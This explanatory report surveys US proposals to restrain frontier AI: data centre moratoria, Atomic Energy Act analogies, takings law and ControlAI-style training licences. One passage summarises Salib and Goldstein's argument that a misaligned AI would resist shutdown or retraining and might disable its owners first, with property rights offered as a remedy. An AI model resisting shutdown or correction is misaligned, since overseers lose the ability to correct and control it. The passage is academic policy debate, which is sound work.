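The bill covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 MW that are equipped for dense computing, meaning either at least 20 kW for a single server rack or liquid cooling of the hardware. An inspector could apply this second test without knowing what the chips were calculating. Adjoining sites under common control count as one, so a company could not avoid the bill by dividing a campus into small parts.

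A 20-megawatt threshold is low for a frontier developer, but a site of that size could still train a large model. If an H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the site could run about 14,000 of them. At the speeds in the European Commission's sample calculation, those chips would take about 150 days to train the 9 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier example.

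From the day the bill was enacted, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading a covered data centre. Work on a half-finished campus would have to stop, whereas many local rules would let it continue. The bill would not shut down data centres already operating. It also does not specify whether replacing old chips with faster ones counts as upgrading. If replacing chips does not count, developers could keep adding a great deal of compute in their existing buildings.

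The halt has no fixed end date and would last until Congress passed one or more laws meeting several conditions. The laws would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity". This requirement alone would create a federal licence for releasing AI. The laws would also have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public. Data centres built afterwards could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the affected communities could reject them.

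Finally, one of these laws would have to end the moratorium expressly. But one Congress cannot bind the next, so a later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions.

The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre and could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill sets no fine or prison sentence for a company that builds anyway, so the government would probably have to ask a court to order it to stop.

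S. 4214 also addresses construction abroad. The Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centres, or for training and deploying AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. The ban would also cover re-exports between foreign countries and transfers within a country. Few countries, if any, have rules on everything from AI approvals to union jobs at data centres, so the ban would probably at first cover most of the world, including American allies. Chip companies would lose most of their AI customers at home and abroad at the same time.

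A government that wanted American chips would then have a strong reason to pass similar laws. The ban would put less pressure on a country that makes its own chips, and it would not stop foreign data centres from using the American hardware they already had.

### Local votes and state-wide pauses

On 3 November 2026, while S. 4214 was still in committee, communities in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, by the National Law Review's count. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Its voters declined to require public hearings before the local government approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Other trackers use slightly different lists, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm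 elections* (2026) gives 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio.

Many of these measures were milder than bans, although some headlines described them all as bans. The most common, particularly in the Midwest, was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 MW. Others paused approvals for a period such as 180 days or gave residents a vote on large projects. Urbana and Hubbard, both in Ohio, adopted outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote. In Kansas, one community adopted a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

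Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had already imposed the first state-wide moratorium by executive order on 14 July, after Maine's governor vetoed a similar bill in the spring. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that New York's environmental department stopped issuing discretionary permits for data centres of 50 MW or more unless it had deemed the application complete. The pause ends when the state finishes writing its standards, or after a year at most.

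Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion. But New York was not a centre of the construction boom. In February it had 148 data centres and only six more in planning, according to Pew figures in Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). The order lets the existing ones keep running.

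Oregon's pause may matter more, because Amazon has over a dozen very large data centres in two of the state's counties. In October, Governor Tina Kotek told Oregon's environmental agency to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centres until July 2027. Most large sites cannot be built without those permits, even on private land, so the directive works as a moratorium although the legislature has not voted on one (KLCC, *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium*, 2026).

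The small city of Umatilla responded by declaring an emergency. According to TechRadar's *Oregon city declares 'state of emergency' after statewide ban*, the city expected to lose about $6 million in revenue, some of it meant for a new police station, and said that more than $5 billion of private investment was at risk. The city had not yet received any of this money, and its existing services were unaffected.

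### The Texas pauses

Texas is a harder test because developers want to build far more there. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection before any could move forward. ERCOT suspended its first group study the same day. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

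National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) identifies two probable exemptions from the order. One covers data centres in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle. The other covers data centres that generate all their own power and never connect to ERCOT's grid. The pause therefore gave developers a reason to build private power plants.

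On 21 September, Abbott closed part of this gap by telling the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres as well. Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, two groups critical of the industry, found that some construction permits were going through despite this second pause, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

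Abbott then lost his bid for re-election, and on 16 November the agency returned to normal reviews, although ERCOT had not finished its audit. The first permit after the pause appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). The grid pause seems to have lasted longer, as there was no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised her own moratorium after taking office in January.

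The audit may help the largest developers. In August, ERCOT's queue held requests for 474 GW, more than five times its grid's record demand. Much of that was speculative, partly because developers apply in several places for a data centre they will build only once. In September, ERCOT provisionally put 66.4 GW of projects in its top tier and excluded 302.2 GW from the first study. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* argues that clearing out weak projects shortens the wait for well-funded ones. It also criticises the order for listing what developers must disclose without setting a standard for passing.

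### How much construction opponents have stopped

The most widely cited count comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) records at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion.

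The projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the two quarters of 2026 add up to $198 billion, although a project delayed in one quarter and blocked in the next could appear twice in the sum. The largest cloud companies expected to make about $745 billion in capital investments during the year, or roughly $370 billion in six months. Comparing these figures does not show that opponents stopped a third of what would otherwise have gone ahead, because the value of a blocked project may cover many years of construction, while the investment figure covers only one year.

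Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, classed $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed, so most of them may still go ahead. According to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025), the tracker's researchers rely on public documents such as news reports and legal filings, and they acknowledge that opposition will rise simply because companies propose more data centres.

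Megawatts give a better idea of the effect on compute. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate found that developers planned to complete 140 projects, with 16 GW of demand, during 2026. It expected 30 to 50% of them to be late (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). If the late projects were of average size, they would account for 5 to 8 GW, leaving 8 to 11 GW to open on time. These are forecasts, and they include delays from shortages of power and grid equipment, so local opposition explains only part of the shortfall.

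Meanwhile, large sites kept opening. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings on its campus in Abilene, Texas, part of the Stargate project for OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI puts those six buildings at 618 MW, according to Kern. Even with H100 chips, which are no longer the best available, a site of that size could in principle train the 9 × 10^25 FLOP model in under five days.

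### Whether a moratorium slows AI

Developers can respond to a local ban by building elsewhere. After New York's order, the data centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that investment would probably leave the state. Higgins reports in *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions* that Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes the moratorium, warned that investment could go overseas. Both predictions come from people who want to discourage moratoria, and nobody has yet shown how many blocked projects were built elsewhere. They are still plausible, because a training run does not need to be near its users, so a developer can choose among many sites with enough power.

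Moving still delays the developer, which has to find new land, apply for new permits and join another grid queue, and may meet the same opposition again. If several states with a lot of planned construction imposed moratoria together, the delays could become serious. Six governors who support moratoria won in November, and their states have 41% of the American data centres awaiting construction, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, published by the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union.

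Sanders's bill would remove the option of moving to another state, and its export ban addresses the argument about moving overseas. Its findings quote industry leaders, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. On this view, a national halt with pressure on other countries could provide the coordination that AI companies say they lack.

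Even if a national halt on new data centres were perfectly enforced, developers could still train new models in existing ones. They could move chips from serving customers to training, and better algorithms would let them do more with the same hardware. The halt would restrict growth in compute, which would probably slow progress more the longer it lasted. It would also favour companies that already had large sites. The National Law Review notes that operating data centres face less competition and may command higher rents when new ones become harder to build.

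The industry's case against moratoria is mainly economic. Amazon said Oregon could lose thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in investment because of its pause. Data centres bring substantial tax revenue, but claims about permanent jobs vary widely. Oracle's representatives promised 1,000 long-term jobs at Abilene, while the Texas Tribune said about 100 people were needed to run the campus.

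Most opponents of data centres have aims other than restraining AI, which is the larger difficulty with using moratoria for that purpose. An organiser in Florida told Capital B that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). In a Gallup poll that Slade and colleagues cite, 72% of respondents raised environmental or quality-of-life concerns. An exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many were worried about AI itself.

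Developers can meet many of these objections without training fewer models. They can pay for new power lines, reuse water and build farther from houses. Virginia now makes large operators pay for transmission equipment that only they need. In November, the US Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would direct federal regulators to protect other electricity customers from data centres' costs, according to Crowell & Moring. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that developers have also begun to sue over local refusals. Some may argue that a moratorium is a taking for which the government owes compensation.

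S. 4214 would halt data centre construction until Congress addressed both the dangers of AI and the price of electricity. Sanders's later Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act targets the models themselves. A voter who opposed a data centre because of her electricity bill might not object to the building or the model if someone else paid for the power.

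## Limiting who may own the technology: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

A moratorium on data centres leaves the chips and models in private hands. In 1946, a year after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US Congress went further with nuclear technology by making the federal government the only lawful owner of the material at the core of a bomb and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Congress later replaced most of this monopoly with licences.

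### The government monopoly

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body of five members, and gave it the property of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. The Act dealt mainly with "fissionable material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can release large amounts of energy in a chain reaction. The Commission owned all such material in the country, including any produced later. It could lend the material to laboratories and hospitals, but never enough for a weapon, and had to recall it from anyone who ignored the safety rules.

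No private person could own a plant for producing fissionable material. The Act exempted research facilities if the Commission thought they could not make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Like a compute threshold, this left small projects alone. Companies could still work in the industry as contractors. Union Carbide, for example, ran government-owned enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Uranium ore was less restricted. It could be privately owned, but transferring it once it was mined required a licence.

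The Act also barred new patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. Inventors had to report new discoveries to the Commission within about 60 days. A patent would have rewarded private work on bombs and required the inventor to publish a description.

The Act's strictest rule covered information. A government document normally becomes secret when an official classifies it, but the Act defined "restricted data" by subject, as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. Such data was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone outside government, until the Commission decided that it was safe to publish. Lawyers call this "born secret". Someone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

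### From ownership to licences

The 1946 Act allowed the Commission to license some civilian uses of atomic energy, but generally not ones that also produced fissionable material. An ordinary uranium reactor produces plutonium as it runs, so a private company could not own a nuclear power station.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* removed this obstacle by letting a company own a reactor if it held a licence from the Commission. Licences lasted up to 40 years and could be renewed. The Commission had to refuse any company it believed foreigners owned or controlled, and any applicant whose reactor would, in its opinion, endanger national defence or public safety. The people who operated the reactor also needed licences. If Congress declared a war or national emergency, the Commission could suspend licences, take back the fuel or run the reactor itself, and would pay compensation for the damage.

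The government still owned the fuel, so a utility paid to use it. The US Congress (1964) ended this arrangement with the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which let companies own the fuel as well. President Johnson said in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964) that government ownership was "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". Companies still needed a licence to acquire, own, import or export nuclear fuel, and private ownership of atomic weapons remained banned.

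Congress had therefore given up ownership but kept control. The change mattered most to companies that wanted to enter the industry. Under the 1946 Act they could make fissionable material in quantity only as government contractors. The 1954 Act let them apply to build a plant, and the Commission was supposed to grant a commercial licence to applicants who met its conditions.

### Why the monopoly worked, and whether it would work for AI

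The 1946 Act was enforceable largely because of circumstances that already existed. Bomb material is a physical substance that is extremely hard to make, and the United States made it at a few enormous sites, mainly Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. The government had already paid for these sites, so Congress did not have to expropriate a private industry.

The monopoly applied only within the United States. The Act made it a crime for Americans to help produce fissionable material in other countries, and it cut off the exchange of information even with Britain, which had worked on the wartime project. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies, and Britain tested one in 1952.

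Chips resemble fissionable material more than any other part of an AI project does, because they are physical and hard to make. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) compares chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. A law modelled on the 1946 Act could make the state the owner of any cluster large enough to train a frontier model within a reasonable time. A cluster of 2,000 H100 chips would take almost three years to train the model in the earlier example, so it might be exempt, but developers could try to link several small clusters.

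Unlike bomb material in 1946, AI chips already belong to private companies, which also use them for ordinary computing. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, perhaps $35 billion at today's prices. That is about a twentieth of what the largest cloud companies expected to invest in 2026. Nationalising their AI hardware would be one of the largest expropriations in history, and it would not cover chips in other countries.

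Model weights are much harder to control through ownership than plutonium. Operators of a nuclear plant can weigh its plutonium and notice if some is missing, which is part of how international inspectors check that countries are not diverting it. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. The state could still take control of a model that existed only on a few secure servers, but legal title would not help it find published or stolen copies.

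Secrecy can delay a rival if few people know the result and others have trouble reproducing it. Mark and Scher recount that, before the United States had a bomb project, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold their findings. One unpublished result showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a faulty measurement, concluded that it would not, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

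AI researchers have already published the basic methods of training large models, and no law can make them secret again. The basic science of nuclear fission was also public by 1946, and the remaining secrets were mostly about engineering. Frontier AI developers also have techniques that they keep secret from competitors. A secrecy law might therefore keep some valuable methods from spreading, but it would do little to stop the companies that already use them.

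### The Progressive case

Secrecy from birth also conflicts with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and the press. American courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are government orders or permit requirements that block speech before publication. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Eight years later, the government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had compiled it from unclassified sources. According to EBSCO, the experts agreed that his information was accurate, but government witnesses thought it could help others build a bomb, while defence witnesses said scientists already knew it.

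In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and replaced it with a preliminary injunction later that month. He accepted that a mistake against the magazine would infringe cherished rights. A mistake against the government, however, "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*. Warren found that publication threatened grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. His injunction is one of the few in American history to prevent the publication of a story, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*

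The injunction against the article lasted about six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court had decided whether the government could stop someone from publishing restricted data they had worked out from public sources.

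A similar law for AI research would be harder to defend. A bomb design leads fairly directly to one weapon, while a more efficient training method has many harmless uses and would cause a catastrophe only after several further steps. Mark and Scher think a ban on publishing AI research would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to persuade a court that the threat from misaligned AI was direct, immediate and irreparable.

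Mark and Scher expect model weights to receive less First Amendment protection than research papers. In the *Bernstein* litigation over an encryption program, a federal appeals court distinguished source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to one another, from object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code because nobody discusses a model's trillions of parameters one by one. The law is still unsettled, but the comparison suggests that Congress could restrict the publication of weights more easily than that of research papers.

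### Whether the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". Under the 1946 Act, the government compensated people for the material and patents it took, but not companies that merely lost the chance to build their own plants. Supreme Court decisions make a roughly similar distinction between seizing property and forbidding a use of it.

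In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the state had banned brewing beer, and a $10,000 brewery was worth at most $2,500 for any other purpose. The Court held that a ban on a harmful use of property was not a taking, so Kansas owed the brewer nothing. In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the city had barred the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower on top of it. The Court again found no taking, after weighing the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

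A ban on training frontier models would probably survive under these decisions. A developer could still sell its chips or use them to serve existing models. It would also struggle to show that it had expected Congress never to regulate frontier training, because its own executives have long warned about the dangers. The developer would have a stronger claim if a ban made specialised hardware worthless, but in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) the Court suggested that owners of commercial goods, more than owners of land, should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless.

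Under a moratorium, the owner can still hope to use the property later. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a planning agency had stopped building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months. The Court held that this was not automatically a taking and that judges should apply the Penn Central factors, though it said a halt of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. Sanders's data centre moratorium has no end date. A company with a half-finished campus would have a better claim than one that had only bought a field, because it had invested more in reliance on its permits.

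Seizure is the most expensive option. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to keep prices high. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay compensation when it physically seizes movable goods, just as it must for land. If the government confiscated a developer's chips, it would almost certainly have to pay for them.

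Model weights are files, so they are more like trade secrets than physical goods. The US Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had submitted secret data to the government to get approval for its pesticides. Disclosing the data could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality when Monsanto submitted it, but not otherwise. A licensing agency that demanded a developer's weights would therefore be less likely to commit a taking if the law stated from the start how the agency could use them. If the state simply copied the weights for its own use, the developer could argue that it had lost the secrecy that made them valuable.

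An order to destroy weights is harder to classify, and the surrender of technology under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would raise the same problem. The developer would lose the property entirely, as in a seizure, but the government would gain nothing it could use. Some older decisions favour the government. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees, without paying for the cedars. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), it denied compensation for oil terminals the US Army had blown up in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese.

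The outcome would probably depend on how well the government could prove that a particular model was dangerous. If the government lost, a court would have to value a product that might have earned billions or might have been unsafe to sell. Because a liability rule entitles the developer only to compensation, its claim might deter Congress from passing such a law but would seldom let it keep the model.

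### Private labour and public stakes

Some opponents of AI regulation want courts to protect AI more strongly as property. *Locke, Meet Claude* (Frazier, 2026), an essay republished by the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, starts from the philosopher John Locke's theory that people acquire property by mixing their labour with unowned things. Frazier treats AI development as an extension of labour. His main example is a user who gradually adapts an AI tool to her own values, documents and work. He argues that the more personal the tool becomes, the stronger the government's reason for interfering with it must be.

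A developer could make a similar argument about a model's weights, since its engineers chose the data, designed the training and corrected the results. But the model also incorporates the labour of the people who wrote the training data, so Locke's theory gives them a claim too. Frazier accuses film studios of abusing copyright to prevent training, which fits poorly with an argument based on respect for labour. He accepts that property has limits, and that a company hoarding scarce data or compute might justify government action. His theory would make a restriction harder to justify but would not rule it out.

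In June 2026, Sanders proposed giving the public a half stake in large AI companies. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, which is hostile to the proposal, reports that his American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual gross receipts. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. The bill counts chip makers and data centre operators as AI companies, and it would require the companies it covers to separate their AI business from their other businesses.

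The government would appoint directors in proportion to its stake. These directors would have to vote for public safety, workers' welfare and other public aims, even when doing so reduced profit. With half the votes, they could block a dangerous training run without any new prohibition, and the company would still own its models.

The fund would also give the government a reason to keep the industry growing. Each year it would pay out 5% of its average value to the public. Sanders estimates that it could hold $7 trillion, which would make the annual payout $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per person. A vote to halt a profitable project could reduce everyone's payment. *Reason* objects that companies run against their own financial interests would ruin the fund. Someone who wants to restrain AI may worry more that voters would come to depend on the payments.

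Existing shareholders would probably call the scheme a taking and cite *Horne*. Sanders calls it a tax, which the government can collect without compensation. A court would have to decide whether a permanent half-share with voting rights is a tax.

### AI systems as owners

Under current law, an AI system is property and cannot own property. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that this should not change even if a system runs and earns money without human help. Fagan would give ownership to the system's creator or, if the creator can't be found, to whoever first takes control of it. If nobody wants to, the government would offer a bounty. Fagan is mainly worried about tax avoidance and other harms from ownerless systems, but the rule would also give regulators someone to hold responsible.

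Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for the opposite reform. They think AI systems should have the right to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages if the systems can pursue long-term goals as well as humans can. Corporations already have these rights. The purpose would be to protect humans, and the argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious.

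Salib and Goldstein begin with an AI whose goals differ from its owner's. The owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has good reason to resist, because either would prevent it from achieving its goals. Each side may then conclude that it should disable the other first. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

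Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side and a mutual attack is worth 1. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4, and its victim gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whether its opponent is peaceful (4 instead of 3) or hostile (1 instead of 0), so both attack and end up with 1.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help much, because it already expects to be switched off. A legal right not to be switched off would be hard to believe, since humans could repeal it once the AI became more dangerous. Trade benefits both sides. Humans might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment, and the AI would need property rights to keep the computing power and contract rights to enforce the deal. If future trade added 5 to the value of peace, each side would get 8 by staying peaceful with a peaceful opponent and only 4 by attacking. Attacking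 would still be the better response to an attacker, so trade makes peace stable only if each side expects the other to stay peaceful.

The main objection is that humans may eventually have nothing to sell. If AI systems did every job better and more cheaply, they would lose little by ending trade with humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans could keep a comparative advantage even then. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs or $50 an hour inspecting laboratories, while a human can earn $20 an hour inspecting laboratories. The AI earns more by designing drugs and paying a human to do the inspections.

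This works only while the AI's time is scarce. If another copy of the AI could do the same inspections for $1 an hour, nobody would pay a human $20. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage, or prevent a sufficiently powerful AI from taking what it wants without paying. Salib and Goldstein think useful trade could last much longer than many people expect, but the AI systems would meanwhile accumulate property, including the computing power that a government might later need to control.

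## A licence to train: ControlAI's three-tier proposal and its forerunners

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors but made them get a licence first. Several campaigners and legislators want to regulate advanced AI in a similar way. A developer could keep its chips and models but would need the government's permission to train or release a powerful model. This is approval regulation, in which a company must satisfy a public authority before it acts.

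The usual alternative is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) argues that this fails for catastrophes, because insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the damage afterwards. A company that caused a catastrophe might go bankrupt after compensating only a few of its victims, and its shareholders would lose no more than they had invested.

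### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. Its short brief for American legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes three licences.

A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold, but only to trigger extra duties. To get the licence, the developer would submit a detailed plan for managing the risks of building the model and using it as intended. The plan would have to include procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable risk.

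Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence if they operated above 10^17 FLOP per second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were, which would make it harder for an unlicensed developer to rent chips. About 100 H100 chips reach this speed at their peak. At half that speed, they would take more than six years to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule would cover clusters far too small to train a frontier model alone. The low threshold would help catch a developer that split its training among many small clusters, but it would also cover universities and small cloud companies.

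The application licence is for companies that build products on a licensed model. They would declare the product's purpose and which sectors would use it. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled one that already had a licence and was not significantly more capable. ControlAI wants to stop a company from getting a general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then selling it for others.

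The regulator would also enforce four prohibitions, even on models below the thresholds. Nobody could build an AI that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks, or one that could escape its designated environment. AI systems would not be allowed to improve or develop other AI systems. Finally, the developer of any system with dangerous capabilities would need a safety case, which the international version of the brief describes as a robust argument for why the AI won't use those capabilities.

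A commission modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission would run the agency. The president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, with a rough balance between the parties. Fees from the regulated companies could fund the agency. A separate board of experts would define the thresholds and could order a dangerous model to be shut down. ControlAI proposes building the agency out of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

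### An imagined application

Suppose a developer wants to train the 9 × 10^25 FLOP model from the earlier example as a general office assistant, using 20,000 H100s rented from a cloud company. The model's training compute is nine times the training threshold, and the cluster's peak speed is about 200 times the compute threshold, so both companies need licences. The cloud company verifies the developer's identity and records which chips it uses. The developer submits a plan covering how it will test the model during training, how it will protect the weights from theft, what results would make it stop, and who can cut off the servers.

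The regulator might first object to how the developer works. Frontier developers now use their own models to write code and run experiments, but ControlAI would forbid AI systems from developing other AI systems. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether similar proposals would cover using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline. A ban that covered this would make the developer give up tools its engineers use every day, but one that didn't might miss the gradual automation of AI research that ControlAI wants to prevent.

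If the developer gets its licence, the run takes about 105 days. A software company that wants to use the finished model to summarise patients' records then applies for an application licence and declares that the product is for health care. The company might also need approval from a medical regulator. If the developer later makes the model much more capable, the company cannot rely on automatic approval for the new version.

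If the regulator refuses the training licence, the developer cannot lawfully start. ControlAI's brief contains no deadline for a decision, no procedure for refusals and no appeal, so Congress would have to add them. Under ordinary American administrative law, the developer could ask a court to overturn an arbitrary refusal, but the case could easily take longer than the training run. In the meantime, a developer with computing contracts it could not cancel would have to find another use for the chips or pay for them to sit idle. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it.

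The developer might also move the training run to a country that required no licence. To address this, ControlAI proposes that other countries set up the same kind of regulator. Its brief for an international audience adds that a regulator could withdraw the licences of a developer that broke one of the four prohibitions, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. A national regulator would struggle to do any of this to a foreign company with its own data centres.

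### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

Researchers and senators had proposed AI licences before. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments needed safety standards for the most capable models, a way to see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. They discussed licensing as one option for enforcement. Some of them worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The AI Act now requires risk assessments like the ones they recommended, but it doesn't require a licence to train.

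That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that called for licensing advanced models. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) explained how licences could apply at successive stages. Microsoft, for example, might need one for the data centres where OpenAI trained its models. OpenAI would need another to train a model there and a third to release it. The senators' framework was only an outline, and the bill they introduced two years later required testing instead of licences.

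The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a complete model bill in April 2024. The blogger thezvi reports in *RTFB* that it would have exempted models below 10^24 FLOP. Developers of larger models would have had to register their training plans, test the models every month, and stop training if a model scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks. Models at or near the frontier would have needed separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights, and deployment. Each permit would have covered one system, so a substantial change would have required a new application. Developers of narrow products such as weather forecasting tools could have used a form of less than two pages.

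The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, had warned that its traditional donors would not fund it. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an essay on the closure, also lists hiring mistakes among the causes. In their last normal week, the staff finished estimating what the model legislation would cost to implement, according to the Center's *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

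Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* (S. 5616) in December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results before releasing such a model. The office would then have had 90 days to complete any review. It could have prohibited the release if the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security that were not sufficiently mitigated. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years.

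S. 5616 was more detailed about refusals than ControlAI's brief. The office would have had to explain its decision, and the developer could have requested a second review and then appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. Each step could have taken another 90 days, so a developer that used both might have waited about nine months in all. It could have used the model internally in the meantime, because the bill restricted only release. The bill lapsed about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended in January 2025.

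Blumenthal and Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), S. 2938, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard for models to meet, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even after an alarming report. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. It could also include nationalisation among the options for managing superintelligence.

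S. 2938 had not moved past referral to committee as of June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it. A later draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office contains a title with the same section headings as S. 2938.

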